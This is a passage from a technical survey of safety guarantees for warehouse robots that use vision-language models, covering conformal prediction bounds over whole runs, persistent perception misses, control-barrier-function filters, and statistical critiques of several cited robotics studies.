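where $\alpha$ is the rate at which the prediction set leaves out a real hazard. With $\alpha=5\%$, $a=20\%$ and $\eta=5\%$, the bound is 6%. Lowering $\alpha$ to 4% doesn't necessarily bring the total back to 5%, because larger sets lead to more questions. If $a$ rises to 30%, the total is 5.5%.

A stricter threshold can increase the total error rate. Suppose lowering $\alpha$ from 2% to 1% makes the robot ask in 70% of hazardous scenes instead of 40%. The total then rises from 4% to 4.5%, because the extra questions add 1.5 percentage points of human error and the lower $\alpha$ removes only 1. Enforcing every reading adds no human error, so it is better for severe hazards whenever the detour is acceptable.

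Human error also makes questions less worthwhile. With $p=25\%$, $\eta=5\%$ and a miss as bad as 4,000 seconds of delay, wrong answers add the equivalent of 50 seconds of delay to each question on average. Asking is then better than taking the detour only if the detour takes more than about 184 seconds, rather than 120.

The experiments on KnowNo, introspective planning and policy steering didn't measure how often people answer correctly or whether frequent questions tire them. The 5% used here is therefore an assumption. If a floor is hard to judge from a photograph, someone may have to go to the aisle to answer, which takes longer.

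Workload is easier to estimate. If ten robots each ask four questions an hour, and each question takes a supervisor 90 seconds, answering them takes the whole hour. Any delay then creates a queue, which gives the supervisor an incentive to answer without looking closely. A warehouse team can measure $\eta$ by mixing in scenes that someone has already inspected and comparing the supervisor's error rates in quiet and busy hours. To be 95% confident that $\eta$ is below 5%, the team needs at least 59 hazardous test scenes with no wrong dismissals. The supervisor should also be able to answer "I can't tell", which the robot would treat as "wet".

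### Planning for every reading

A planner can sometimes find a sequence of actions that works under every reading of the scene, so the robot doesn't need to ask a person. Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Robust Visual Planning under Partial Observability and Perceptual Uncertainty*, do this with a system called RoVLaP. A VLM estimates the probability of each relevant fact, such as whether a cabinet is open. The system combines these facts into possible states of the world and collects the most likely states until their total probability reaches a threshold $\theta$. It then looks for one plan that reaches the goal from all of them.

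In one simulated example, the robot has to put a bowl in the sink, but the bowl is hidden in a closed cabinet. A system that plans directly from the image tells the robot to grasp the bowl, which fails. RoVLaP has the robot open the cabinet first, a plan that works whether or not the bowl is inside. The only evidence is this and one other worked example, so it doesn't show how often such plans exist or succeed.

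Azran and colleagues prove that their method lowers the probability of an unsafe action by at least $\theta$ minus the probability of the most likely state, compared with planning from that state alone. If $\theta=0.95$ and the most likely state has a probability of 0.60, the reduction is at least 35 percentage points. But these probabilities come from the VLM and are not conformally calibrated. The system also treats each new image as independent evidence. Starting from even odds, if the VLM gives "dry" a probability of 80% in each of ten nearly identical images, the combined odds of "dry" are about a million to one, even though the last nine images add almost no information.

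A conformal prediction set could replace the collected states. If the set contains the true reading with probability at least $1-\alpha$, a plan that is safe for every reading in the set is safe with at least that probability, provided the robot can carry it out.

When no plan works for every collected state, RoVLaP lowers $\theta$, removing the least likely states until a plan works for the rest. In an aisle with no other route, this could remove "wet floor" from the set because it blocks the way. The warehouse robot should instead keep "wet floor" in the set and ask a person.

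## From the error rate of one query to the safety of a whole run

Most of the bounds so far apply to a single scene, but a robot that queries its VLM every four seconds makes 200 queries in under 14 minutes. Suppose the VLM misses a hazard in 1% of queries. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one in a run of 200 queries is

$$1-0.99^{200}\approx 87\%.$$

If the misses always occur together, so that a run has either 200 of them or none, the chance that a run contains a miss is 1%. The miss rate per query is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine how many runs contain a miss.

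The union bound limits the probability of at least one of several events to the sum of their probabilities, with no assumption about dependence. Here the sum is 200%, which is useless as a limit. Getting a 5% bound for the run this way would require a miss rate of at most 0.025% per query, and a conformal threshold for that rate needs at least 3,999 labelled cases.

### Misses that last

Consecutive frames are neither independent nor identically distributed. Glare that hides a puddle in one frame probably hides it in the next. The glare also shifts as the robot moves, and the next aisle has different light. If the 200 queries come from 20 separate encounters of ten frames each, and every miss lasts a whole encounter, about 18% of runs contain a miss.

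*From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) reports that when VLMs received the same query several times, 76–99% of their misses on object-detection images recurred in every call. In a test of where to click on a screen, a second call to GPT-6.1 caught 4 of its 23 errors, while a different model caught 14. The images did not change between calls, so a moving robot's misses should persist less.

Object detectors on vehicles show the same pattern from frame to frame. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes a car that a laser-based detector lost for three time steps, probably because the car was distant and black. Before that, the tracking software put the probability that the car existed at 99.9%. If misses were independent with a probability of 5%, three in a row would lower this to 11%, although the car was still there. A model that allows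 misses to persist lowers it only to 87.5%. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a vehicle directly ahead that went undetected for 38 frames.

The length of a gap in detection can matter more than the overall detection rate. In driving simulations from *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), detecting the vehicle ahead in more than about 75% of frames did not reduce collisions further, but the duration of the gaps had a much larger effect. *The missing link* (2021) therefore calls for the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough, to include a "linking expression" that uses single-frame error rates to bound the chance of a dangerous sequence of errors. The expression can differ between conditions because rain, for example, may cluster errors that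 would otherwise be scattered.

### Scoring a run by its worst query

Engineers can do without a linking expression if they calibrate on whole runs. Let $s(x_{i,t},y_{i,t})$ be the nonconformity score of query $t$ in run $i$. The run's score is the largest of these:

$$S_i=\max_t\; s(x_{i,t},y_{i,t}).$$

The threshold $\hat q$ is the usual conformal quantile of the $n$ run scores. A new run's score is at most $\hat q$ exactly when every query in the run scores at most $\hat q$. If the runs are exchangeable, the prediction sets therefore contain the truth at every query in at least $1-\alpha$ of runs. The queries within a run can depend on each other in any way, and the runs can differ in length.

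Ren and colleagues introduced this approach for KnowNo, scoring each sequence of actions by its least confident step. Kim and colleagues score all of a forecast's objects and times together for the same reason. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses the maximum score per run to detect failures of a two-armed robot. It notes that changes in the environment, hardware wear and sensor drift can still break exchangeability between runs.

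But each run supplies only one calibration score, so a 1% bound takes at least 99 labelled runs, or 19,800 images at 200 queries per run. To save labour, someone can walk the route before each run and mark the hazards on a map, so that software can identify which images show them. As with scenes, the team should leave out runs without hazards.

With 99 runs, the threshold is the highest score, so one unusable VLM reply among the 19,800 makes it infinite. With 299 runs, the threshold stays finite if at most two runs contain such a reply. The bound still holds only on average over calibration sets. If the run scores are continuous and independent, a team that calibrates on 99 runs has a 37% chance of a true failure rate above 1%.

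Calibration runs must be produced in the same way as deployed runs, with the same routes, shifts, speeds and software. The robot must also behave the same way in both, since a new threshold changes where it drives and what its camera sees. Longer runs have more chances for a miss. If a robot makes 30 deliveries in a shift and each independently has a 1% chance of a miss, about 26% of shifts will contain at least one.

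*Perceive With Confidence* shows how much the choice of unit can change a margin. It compares two methods, one that scores each calibration room by its worst robot position and one that averages errors over both positions and rooms. For an 85% safety target, the first method enlarged obstacles by 73 centimetres and the second by 2. In tests with 30 arrangements of chairs in a real room, a four-legged robot was safe in 90% of trials with the first margin and hit a chair in half of the trials with the second.

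A simultaneous guarantee requires larger boxes, which mark more of the floor as occupied, but the robot can recover some of that floor by using the overlap of boxes from different views. If the enlarged box contains the obstacle from every position, their overlap also contains it, so the robot can treat everything outside the overlap as free. If each view had only its own guarantee, one box that missed part of the obstacle would remove that part from the map.

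*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes using the maximum score over a whole run as simple but conservative, and instead uses a threshold that varies with time. One part of the calibration data determines the average score at each time, and the rest determines how far a run's scores may deviate from that average. A warehouse team could use this if scores are always higher near the sunlit loading dock and the robot reaches the dock at a similar point in each run.

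### When one good look is enough

A robot doesn't need to recognise a stationary puddle in every image. One detection is enough if it comes before the robot reaches the water and the constraint stays on the map. The run's score can then use the best look at each hazard:

$$S_i=\max_{h}\;\min_{t\in T_h}\; s(x_{i,t},h),$$

where $T_h$ contains the queries made while the robot can still avoid hazard $h$. This gives a less cautious threshold than requiring every query to succeed. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses a related score for a robot that may spill something. Each calibration run that ended in a spill gets a score of one minus the highest spill probability predicted at any step, so a single clear warning is enough.

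Persistent errors make it more likely that every look misses a hazard. If each look has a 25% chance of missing it, three independent looks all miss it 1.6% of the time, but three looks that always give the same result all miss it 25% of the time.

### CORE's bound on entering an undetected hazard

Ravichandran and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for CORE, on the chance that the robot ever enters an unsafe region it hasn't detected. Their detection function $m(r)$ is a lower bound on the probability that a new image reveals an unsafe region at distance $r$. It falls with distance and is zero beyond the sensing range.

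Now let $r_t$ be the distance at time $t$ to the nearest undetected unsafe region, and define

$$D_t=\frac{c}{r_t+\ell},$$

where $c$ and $\ell$ are positive constants. $D_t$ rises as the robot approaches the region and reaches its maximum, $c/\ell$, when the robot enters it. The robot has to collect images often enough, or drive slowly enough, to keep the expected value of $D_t$ at or below $c(\delta-\gamma)/\ell$. Here $\delta$ is the total risk allowed, and $\gamma$ is the part set aside for contexts in which the detection function is too optimistic, such as a type of hazard that the VLM never recognises.

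The proof then uses Ville's inequality for non-negative supermartingales. A supermartingale is a random process whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never higher than its current value. If a non-negative supermartingale starts at $X_0$, its chance of ever reaching $X_0/a$ is at most $a$. For example, a gambler who has one euro, plays only fair games and can't borrow has at most a 10% chance of ever holding ten euros. Likewise, $D_t$ has at most a $\delta-\gamma$ chance of ever rising from $c(\delta-\gamma)/\ell$ to $c/\ell$. Adding $\gamma$ by the union bound gives a total risk of at most $\delta$, however many queries the robot makes.

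To estimate $m$, Ravichandran and colleagues tested the VLM on 100 images from their experimental setup. It predicted the unsafe regions correctly in 85% of them, and they lowered this estimate to 75% to allow for sampling error. They assumed a top speed of 0.35 metres per second and about 3 seconds per answer, so the robot gets three answers while covering 4 metres. With $c=1$ and $\ell=0.1$, they obtained a certificate at $\delta=0.1$, meaning that at least 90% of runs should be safe.

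The certificate depends on the three looks being independent. The main text assigns a third of the risk to $\gamma$, but the appendix calculation sets $\gamma$ to zero, which Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge is not conservative. If about 38% of misses lasted through all three looks, the chance of missing a hazard every time would reach 10%. The lowest persistence in *From Seeing to Reporting* is twice that 38%, although its images didn't change between calls. Ravichandran and colleagues' fallback treats every miss as permanent, which guarantees safety in only 75% of runs.

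The assumed timing is also optimistic. Elsewhere the paper reports an average VLM latency of 4.1 to 4.4 seconds, which allows only two complete looks in 4 metres. Two independent looks both fail 6.25% of the time. The map also uses a majority vote, so a detection on the third look might not outweigh two earlier looks that marked the same floor as safe.

A more basic problem is that a run can contain several hazards. Ville's inequality requires that the expected value never rise, but it does rise when the robot passes one hazard and heads for another. A footnote notes that the supermartingale property can fail when $D_t$ is low and appeals to a broader class of processes, but limiting the expected value at each moment doesn't limit the chance of ever reaching the maximum. If a run has ten hazards and the robot gets three independent looks at each, a 1.6% chance of missing a given hazard on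 all three looks becomes a 14.6% chance of missing at least one hazard that way. The 90% certificate therefore seems to cover one approach to one hazard, not a run of any length.

### What CORE's trials can confirm

Ravichandran and colleagues point to CORE's success rate of about 93% on hazardous tasks in simulation as validation of the 90% guarantee. The Clopper-Pearson method gives exact confidence intervals for the success counts that their percentages imply:

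| Trials | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, hazardous tasks | 28 of 30 | 77.9–99.2% |
| Simulation, all tasks | 57 of 60 | 86.1–99.0% |
| Physical robot, hazardous tasks | 13 of 15 | 59.5–98.3% |
| Physical robot, all tasks | 26 of 30 | 69.3–96.2% |

All four intervals include 90%, so the trials neither confirm nor refute the guarantee. A robot that failed 15% of hazardous tasks would have about a 15% chance of two or fewer failures in 30. Only the rows for hazardous tasks are relevant, because a robot can't enter a hazard on a task that has none.

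Even these intervals are too narrow, because the 30 simulated trials were six tasks repeated five times from different starting positions. In one trial of the hospital task, the VLM listed a bin and a table but left out a wet-floor sign visible in the image. It got the other four trials right, so at least this miss depended on the view. On the physical robot, most failures came from grounding, but the 100 calibration images tested only the VLM's choice of constraints.

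### Keeping the right action at every step

Two navigation studies apply run-level scores to a VLM or a similar model, but neither concerns hazards. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) studies simulated agents that follow written directions through a building, choosing at each step to stop or move to a neighbouring viewpoint. Its method, episode-normalized conformal prediction, divides each action's score by $2-p_{\max}$, where $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability the model gives to any action at that step. The run's score is the largest score of a correct action in the run.

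The division loosens the cut-off when the model is unsure. Suppose the score is one minus an action's probability and the calibrated threshold is 0.6. If $p_{\max}$ is 0.95, the set includes every action with a probability of at least 37%. If $p_{\max}$ is 0.5, the cut-off falls to 10%.

Feliren and colleagues calibrated in buildings that the models had seen in training and tested in new ones. For the DUET model with a 90% target, treating each step as a separate calibration case covered 85.4% of steps, and the sets averaged 2.6 actions. Run-level calibration covered 96.5% of steps, but the sets averaged 6.7 actions because a single difficult step determines a run's score. Run-level calibration met its target for *step* coverage in every reported test.

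Coverage of whole runs was less reliable. Across 300 random splits of data from the same pool, it was within 0.2 percentage points of the target on average, but in new buildings it fell below the target in five of six combinations of model and benchmark. This can happen even when step coverage is high. If 96.5% of steps are covered on a ten-step route, the share of runs covered at every step can be anywhere from 65% to 96.5%.

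Feliren and colleagues also had DUET ask for help when its prediction set was large. It succeeded in 71.2% of runs without help, and in 91.1% when it asked for help whenever the set had more than eight actions, which happened at 32.3% of steps. The help came from a simulator that always gave the right answer. They note that each intervention changes what the agent sees next, so their coverage guarantee doesn't extend to these assisted runs.

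*CPNAV* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues) calibrates a robot that searches an unfamiliar apartment for an object such as a chair. A VLM scores each possible move. During calibration, the robot explores until it finds the object, and software then picks a reference route, the one whose lowest-scoring move has the highest score. One minus the lowest score on this route is the run's nonconformity score. In use, the robot discards every move that scores below the calibrated cut-off and backtracks when no moves are left. This guarantees that the robot keeps every move on the reference route in at least $1-\alpha$ of runs.

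The paper gives $\alpha$ as 45% in one place and 30% in another, and is also inconsistent about the size of the calibration set, which it gives as 1,000 or 500 runs. In simulation, success rose from 81% without calibration to 86% with it, and the average distance fell from 35 to 29 metres. Some reported rates, such as 76.67%, are impossible with the stated 200 test runs but possible with 300. Even with 300 independent runs per method, chance would produce a gap of five points or more about one time in ten.

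On a physical robot, Chen and colleagues report 20 successes in 24 runs with calibration and 16 in 24 without. The exact confidence intervals for the success rates are 63–95% and 45–84%, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. A risk of 30% may be tolerable in a search, where a robot that discards a good move can often find another route, but it may be too high for a warehouse robot that can't undo driving through a puddle.

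### How many test runs a claim needs

A team can check a run-level claim without relying on the theory behind it. It freezes the system, carries out $n$ independent runs and counts the runs with a failure. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit on $p$ at 95% confidence:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. After 30 runs without a failure, the exact limit is 9.5%, and after 300 it is just under 1%. Any failures raise the number of runs needed:

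| Claimed failure rate | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 runs | 46 runs | 61 runs |
| Below 5% | 59 runs | 93 runs | 124 runs |
| Below 1% | 299 runs | 473 runs | 628 runs |

CORE failed in two of 30 simulated hazardous trials. With two failures, it would take 61 independent trials to support its 90% guarantee. Repeating a few tasks many times provides weaker evidence than running the same number of independent trials. If the outcome depended entirely on the task, 30 successes on six tasks would count as six independent runs, and the upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be 39%.

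For a 1% claim, the warehouse team needs at least 99 hazardous runs for calibration and another 299 for the test. At 14 minutes each, these runs take about 93 hours of driving. If only one run in five contains a hazard, the team has to make about 2,000 runs to collect them. Staging hazards would reduce that number, but a sign put out by an engineer for a test may be easier to see than one a cleaner has placed behind a pallet.

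The team has to fix the number of runs in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes the limit too low. If the team changes the prompt after a failure, it has to restart the count from zero. Someone also has to inspect the route for each run, since a robot that drives through an undetected puddle will record the delivery as a success.

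## Combining the statistical bound with the safety filter's guarantee

A run-level bound limits how often a run contains any error in the VLM's constraints. The safety filter guarantees that the robot stays inside the set those constraints define. A team needs both to claim that the warehouse robot stays out of real hazards.

### The combined bound

Let $\mathcal{S}(t)$ be the states that are truly safe at time $t$, and let $\hat{\mathcal{S}}(t)$ be the set that the filter enforces. Suppose that:

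- with probability at least $1-\delta$, $\hat{\mathcal{S}}(t)$ lies inside $\mathcal{S}(t)$ throughout the run;
- the filter keeps the robot's state $x(t)$ in $\hat{\mathcal{S}}(t)$ as long as its assumptions hold, and the probability that they fail at some point in the run is at most $\varepsilon$.

Then

$$P\big(x(t)\in\mathcal{S}(t)\text{ throughout the run}\big)\;\ge\;1-\delta-\varepsilon.$$

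If the enforced set lies inside the true one and the filter's assumptions hold, then $x(t)$ is always in $\hat{\mathcal{S}}(t)$ and therefore in $\mathcal{S}(t)$. The robot can be unsafe only if at least one of these conditions fails, which has probability at most $\delta+\varepsilon$ by the union bound. This bound holds regardless of how the two failures depend on each other.

Suppose the team accepts a violation in 5% of hazardous runs. It allots 3% to missed hazards, 1% to location errors and 1% to dynamics errors, in which the robot moves differently from the filter's model. Here $\delta=4\%$ and $\varepsilon=1\%$, so the robot stays safe in at least 95% of hazardous runs. If the three errors were independent, the total would be 4.93%, so assuming independence would barely tighten the bound.

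The 3% in the budget determines the threshold for imposing a constraint, and the 1% for location determines the margin around each region. The team should calibrate that margin using only runs in which the VLM named every hazard, because missed hazards have infinite location scores and are already included in the budget as misses.

For dynamics errors, the team can tighten the filter's condition by an allowance $w$:

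$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\;\ge\;-\kappa\big(h(x)\big)+w.$$

The dynamics error is then the share of runs in which $h$ at any point falls more than $w$ faster than the model predicts. With $\kappa(h)=0.25\,h$ and $w=0.05$ metres per second, a robot driving straight at a region must stop 20 centimetres short of it.

Each 1% bound needs at least 99 calibration runs, but the same runs can serve all three bounds because the proof doesn't require the bounds to be independent. All three hold only on average over calibration sets. If the team instead chooses each threshold so that its bound holds with 95% confidence, it can be at least 85% confident that all three bounds hold.

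This budget does not allow for other failures. If the filter has no valid command at some point in 2% of runs, the guarantee drops from 95% to 93%.

### How a new constraint breaks the filter's assumptions

Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, argues that many papers on CBFs assume, without proving it, that their function $h$ is a CBF. The standard theorem guarantees safety for a suitably smooth controller only if $h$ is a CBF, meaning that at every relevant state some physically possible command satisfies the CBF condition. Engineers who measure the distance to an obstacle, call it a CBF and cite the theorem have assumed that a safe controller exists. Kim calls such an unverified function a candidate CBF, and the distance to a region that the VLM has just drawn is only a candidate in this sense.

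**No feasible command.** Inertia can make a geometrically safe state unrecoverable. If a robot moves towards a region at speed $v$ and can brake at no more than $a$, it needs a distance of at least

$$\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A loaded robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second and braking at 0.5 metres per second squared needs 2.25 metres to stop. If the VLM marks a puddle region two metres ahead, the robot is outside the region but cannot brake in time to stay out of it.

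Ravichandran and colleagues argue that a command of zero is always valid. This works if the robot stops the moment it receives that command. Kim points out that many demonstrations use models in which the robot does stop instantly, and that simple geometric constraints would also prevent collisions in these models. These demonstrations therefore provide little support for claims about robots with inertia.

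The slope of $\kappa$ also affects how hard the robot must brake. If the robot slows down along $v=\gamma h$, it has to brake at $\gamma v$. At 1.5 metres per second, $\gamma=0.25$ requires braking at 0.375 metres per second squared, which the loaded robot can manage. With $\gamma=2$ it could approach much faster, but at the same speed it would need to brake at 3 metres per second squared, six times its limit.

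**A region that already contains the robot.** The theorem assumes that the robot starts inside the safe set, which is false if a new region already contains the robot. Suppose the region extends half a metre past the robot, so $h=-0.5$. With $\kappa(h)=0.25\,h$, the condition requires the robot to move towards the edge, but the required speed falls as it gets closer. If the robot moves no faster than required, it is still 18 centimetres inside after four seconds and takes about 16 seconds to get within a centimetre of the edge. A team that wants the robot out sooner needs a separate exit rule.

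When a region moves, $h$ changes even if the robot stands still. Kim calls this a drift that the robot cannot control, so any guarantee needs a limit on how fast the obstacle can move. If the keep-out region around a forklift is two metres away and approaching at one metre per second, the robot has to retreat at half a metre per second or faster to satisfy the condition with $\gamma=0.25$.

A VLM's answer can also change $h$ abruptly. A new region might reduce $h$ from three metres to one in a single control step, and no command can prevent that. The guarantee therefore has to restart at every update from the robot's current state.

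Constraints can conflict even when each is feasible alone, so engineers have to check the whole set at every update, including regions from earlier answers. They also have to check how the solver behaves when it switches from one limiting constraint to another. Kim notes that this switch can make the command jump, which breaks the theorem's smoothness condition.

### What happens during a four-second query

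An answer describes the scene when the camera took the image, and the robot has moved since then. The table shows how far it travels if each query takes four seconds, the next begins as soon as the last ends, and the robot brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared:

| Speed (m/s) | Distance during one query | Including braking | If the hazard comes into view just after an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.0 m | 1.1 m | 2.1 m |
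| 0.5 | 2.0 m | 2.3 m | 4.3 m |
| 1.0 | 4.0 m | 5.0 m | 9.0 m |
| 1.5 | 6.0 m | 8.3 m | 14.3 m |

The last column shows the worst case, in which the robot has to wait for one answer that doesn't include the hazard and then for another that does. If the VLM can recognise a puddle from four metres away, the robot has to stay below 0.47 metres per second to be sure of stopping in time.

For stationary hazards, the robot can avoid this problem by entering only areas that the VLM has finished assessing. Slow answers then delay the robot but don't make it less safe. This doesn't work for a forklift moving at two metres per second, which travels eight metres if the VLM takes four seconds to answer. The keep-out region would have to be eight metres wider by the time the answer arrived and keep growing until the next one. A more practical approach is to track the forklift continuously with a laser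 scanner and use the VLM only to identify it.

Calibration also has to include the delay. If the team scores each answer against the scene in the image the VLM received, $\delta$ does not account for changes that occurred while the VLM was processing it. The score should compare the constraint with the real hazard while the robot relies on that constraint.

### From a predicted fall to a braking command

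*Predictive Semantic Safety*, by Kim and colleagues, addresses several of these problems with a system that forecasts where objects will be and allows only commands that leave the robot able to brake safely. Kim also wrote the critique of CBFs.

It starts with a short video and measurements of how each object has been moving. A VLM first describes the physical interaction, then answers a structured query about the object and how and when it will move. For a loose ceiling fixture, the answer includes an interval in which the fixture may detach, such as the next eight seconds. The software chooses up to 17 detachment times from this interval and calculates how the fixture would fall in each case. For a stack of boxes or a row of dominoes, the VLM predicts positions directly, at five moments over the next 2.5 seconds.

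Each calibration run then gets one score:

$$R=\max_{j,k,\tau}\frac{\|p_j(\tau)-\hat p_j(\tau;t_k)\|}{\sigma_j(\tau;t_k)},$$

where $p_j(\tau)$ is the true position of object $j$ at time $\tau$, $\hat p_j(\tau;t_k)$ is the position predicted from the observation at time $t_k$, and $\sigma_j$ is the largest error in the training data for that prediction time. Dividing by $\sigma_j$ prevents the least predictable moments from setting the margin for all the others. With 1,000 calibration runs and a 5% error rate, the threshold $\hat q$ is the 951st smallest score.

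The system assumes that each object could be anywhere within $\hat q\,\sigma_j$ of its predicted position. It adds the object's known radius and the spread between the possible falls to that distance, which gives the radius of a disc around the predicted position. If the runs are exchangeable, the discs contain all the listed objects at all the listed times in at least 95% of runs. The guarantee doesn't cover the moments between those times.

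The filter next considers a backup manoeuvre, which here is simply braking. It calculates where the robot would go if it braked now, and checks that this path avoids the discs at the corresponding times and ends in a state from which the robot can remain safe. If $\xi$ is the clearance at some point on the braking path, $\pi_b$ is the braking command and $A$ describes how the current command affects the clearance, the condition is

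$$A\,(u-\pi_b)\;\ge\;-\kappa(\xi).$$

When $u=\pi_b$, the left side is zero. The right side is zero or negative as long as the clearance is not negative, so braking satisfies the condition. Backup-based filters specify a safe controller and check that it works from the current state, which addresses the objection that they assume one.

The guarantee still assumes that the robot starts in a state from which braking works, that the model of its motion is accurate, and that other constraints, such as those for fixed obstacles, are compatible with the predictive ones. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that they use a simplified model and have not proved that a four-legged robot's whole body will follow the commands. In a warehouse, the choice of backup also matters, because a robot that brakes may stop in a forklift lane.

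Before the filter uses a new prediction, the system confirms the objects' identities and the time interval, then checks that braking still works from the current state and that the full set of constraints has a solution. If an update fails, the filter keeps using the old prediction only while it is still valid. The system does not take a missing prediction to mean that there is no obstacle. If no valid prediction remains, the robot carries out an emergency response, which has no safety guarantee of its own.

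Each prediction also carries the capture time of its image, so a late answer covers less of the future but doesn't shift the predicted event. This limits how slow the VLM can be. With the 4.1-second delay that Ravichandran and colleagues measured, a 2.5-second forecast of a falling stack would expire before it arrived.

### What the simulated falls show

Kim and colleagues tested five methods on 30 simulated events, each with five starting positions for the robot. An episode counted as safe if the robot avoided every collision, even if it never reached its goal:

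| Method | Safe episodes |
|---|---|
| CBF using current geometry | 20.0% |
| OmniVLA, a learned navigation model with no filter | 37.3% |
| Backup filter using current geometry | 43.3% |
| Predictive filter without the conformal margin | 98.7% |
| Predictive filter with the conformal margin | 99.3% |

In one of the ceiling-fixture trials, the robot began braking 2.9 seconds before the fixture came loose. It waited until the fixture had fallen and then drove around the debris. Without the forecast, the robot continued underneath and the fixture hit it.

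The filters that used current geometry had little chance of preventing a collision in this scenario because they ignored an object until its lowest point was 55 centimetres above the floor. A fixture falling from 2.5 metres reaches that height less than a tenth of a second before it lands. A fixed keep-out region under the loose fixture would probably have prevented many of these collisions too, but the study didn't test one. The comparison therefore shows that the robot needed a warning about the fixture, but it doesn't show whether that warning had to be a detailed forecast.

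The one-episode difference between the last two rows could easily be chance. If the true collision rates were 1.33% and 0.67%, an experiment would need about 3,500 episodes per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The margin may have mattered little here because a robot that brakes early can often avoid a collision even if a predicted position is wrong.

The 95% guarantee on object positions assumes a given list of objects and a limit on each object's size. Someone has to specify the list independently of the VLM's predictions, since otherwise an object that the VLM overlooked would also be missing from the score. In the combined bound, the 5% error rate covers only the positions of listed objects. If a VLM supplies the list and omits a hazard in 3% of runs, the combined error bound rises to 8% before counting any dynamics errors. The method also assumes that the robot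 doesn't affect the objects, so it would not apply to a stack that the robot might bump.

### Shielding when the robot is unsure of its state

A shield is a safety filter for systems with a finite number of states and actions. It lists the actions that are safe enough in each state. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) combines a shield with conformal prediction for a robot that estimates its state from camera images. The robot may take an action only if the shield permits it for every state in the prediction set.

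They prove a run-level bound for a robot that always knows its true state. The shield permits an action if, with the best choices afterwards, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps is at most $\lambda$. If the robot starts safe and never runs out of permitted actions, its probability of becoming unsafe within $n'$ steps is at most

$$1-(1-\lambda)^{n'}.$$

This bound weakens quickly. At $\lambda=10\%$, the strictest setting in the experiments, it reaches 96% after 30 steps. Keeping it at 5% over 30 steps would require a $\lambda$ of about 0.17%.

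Scarbro and colleagues leave the run-level guarantee for a robot that may misjudge its state to future work. They also defer a weaker guarantee about each individual action, because the shield changes which states the robot visits, so the calibration images may no longer represent them. They suggest collecting new images with the shield active, recalibrating and repeating, but they haven't shown that this process leads to a valid guarantee.

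They tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot that follows the centre line of an airport taxiway. They divided its position and heading into 15 states and used 15% of 5,500 images for calibration. They calculated failure probabilities from a model of the robot and its measured perception errors, rather than by counting failures in trials.

Raising the coverage target from 95% to 99% or 99.5% made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway, but more likely to get stuck because no action was safe for every state in the set. Compared with an ordinary shield, the robot got stuck only slightly more often at 95% and was more likely to complete its run. At the higher targets, it was less likely to complete its run than with an ordinary shield.

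### Checking a learned filter

Some filters learn from experience which states are recoverable, because an exact calculation would take too long. They use a value function that estimates how close the system will come to failure under a learned safe controller. If the estimate is too optimistic, the filter intervenes too late.

In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) use conformal prediction to correct for the value function's overestimates. They take one state from each of 10,000 simulated runs, let the safe controller take over from there, and record how far the value function overestimated the outcome. They use the conformal threshold for these errors as a safety margin. The system switches to the safe controller whenever the predicted value of the next state is at or below this margin.

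In a simulated overtaking task with three vehicles, the unfiltered car had a violation in 46% of 50 trials. Five filters that differed only in their random starting weights had violation rates from 2% to 22%. The filter with the highest rate had the largest conformal margin. Tabbara and colleagues attribute this to the margin making the safe controller take over in situations unlike those it had trained on. A more cautious threshold can therefore make a learned filter more dangerous. Choosing among the five filters at each step gave a violation rate of 4%, close to the best single filter's 2%.

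Because the margin changes the car's behaviour, the calibration states may not represent those it meets later. The researchers therefore add a second check on whole runs. They freeze the system, carry out $N$ new runs and count the $k$ runs with a violation. The certified probability that another run is safe is

$$\frac{N-k}{N+1}.$$

With two violations in 50 runs, the formula gives 94.1%. The proof sets the conformal error rate after the violations are counted, but the usual theorem requires a rate fixed in advance. The formula is still valid on average, for the same reason as Hu and colleagues' bound on failures to generate an answer. A team that wants 95% confidence in its own system can use the Clopper-Pearson bound, which gives about 88%.

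Successful trials can't prove that the robot will never leave the safe set. As Kim argues, a system that succeeds a million times can still fail the next time. The certificate only describes how often the robot will leave the set, and the combined bound needs only that kind of estimate for $\varepsilon$. If the warehouse team includes the VLM in the check, the result covers missed hazards, delays and filter failures together, so the team doesn't need an error budget. But the result doesn't show which part to improve, and the team has to repeat the runs after every change.

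### Calibrating how the robot moves

The 1% for dynamics errors depends on the floor, because a robot may take longer to stop on a wet surface than its model predicts. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) uses camera images to adjust for this. The method reduces a labelled image of the ground ahead to six numbers and combines them with the robot's velocity and command. A decision tree sorts these inputs into groups with similar prediction errors, and each group gets its own conformal threshold. The method guarantees that, within each group, the predicted region contains the robot's next state at least 90% of the time.

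They simulated a robot on four maps with slippery areas, where it moved 1.3 times as far as its model predicted. Their method used calibration data only from the *other* three maps:

| Method | Coverage on normal ground | Coverage on slippery ground | Region size on normal ground, relative to the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 90% | 6.4% | 1.0 |
| One threshold everywhere | 100% | 62–72% | 41–53 |
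| Groups based on velocity and command only | 100% | 89–91% | 58–61 |
| Groups that also use images | 91% | 91–94% | 1.0–1.1 |

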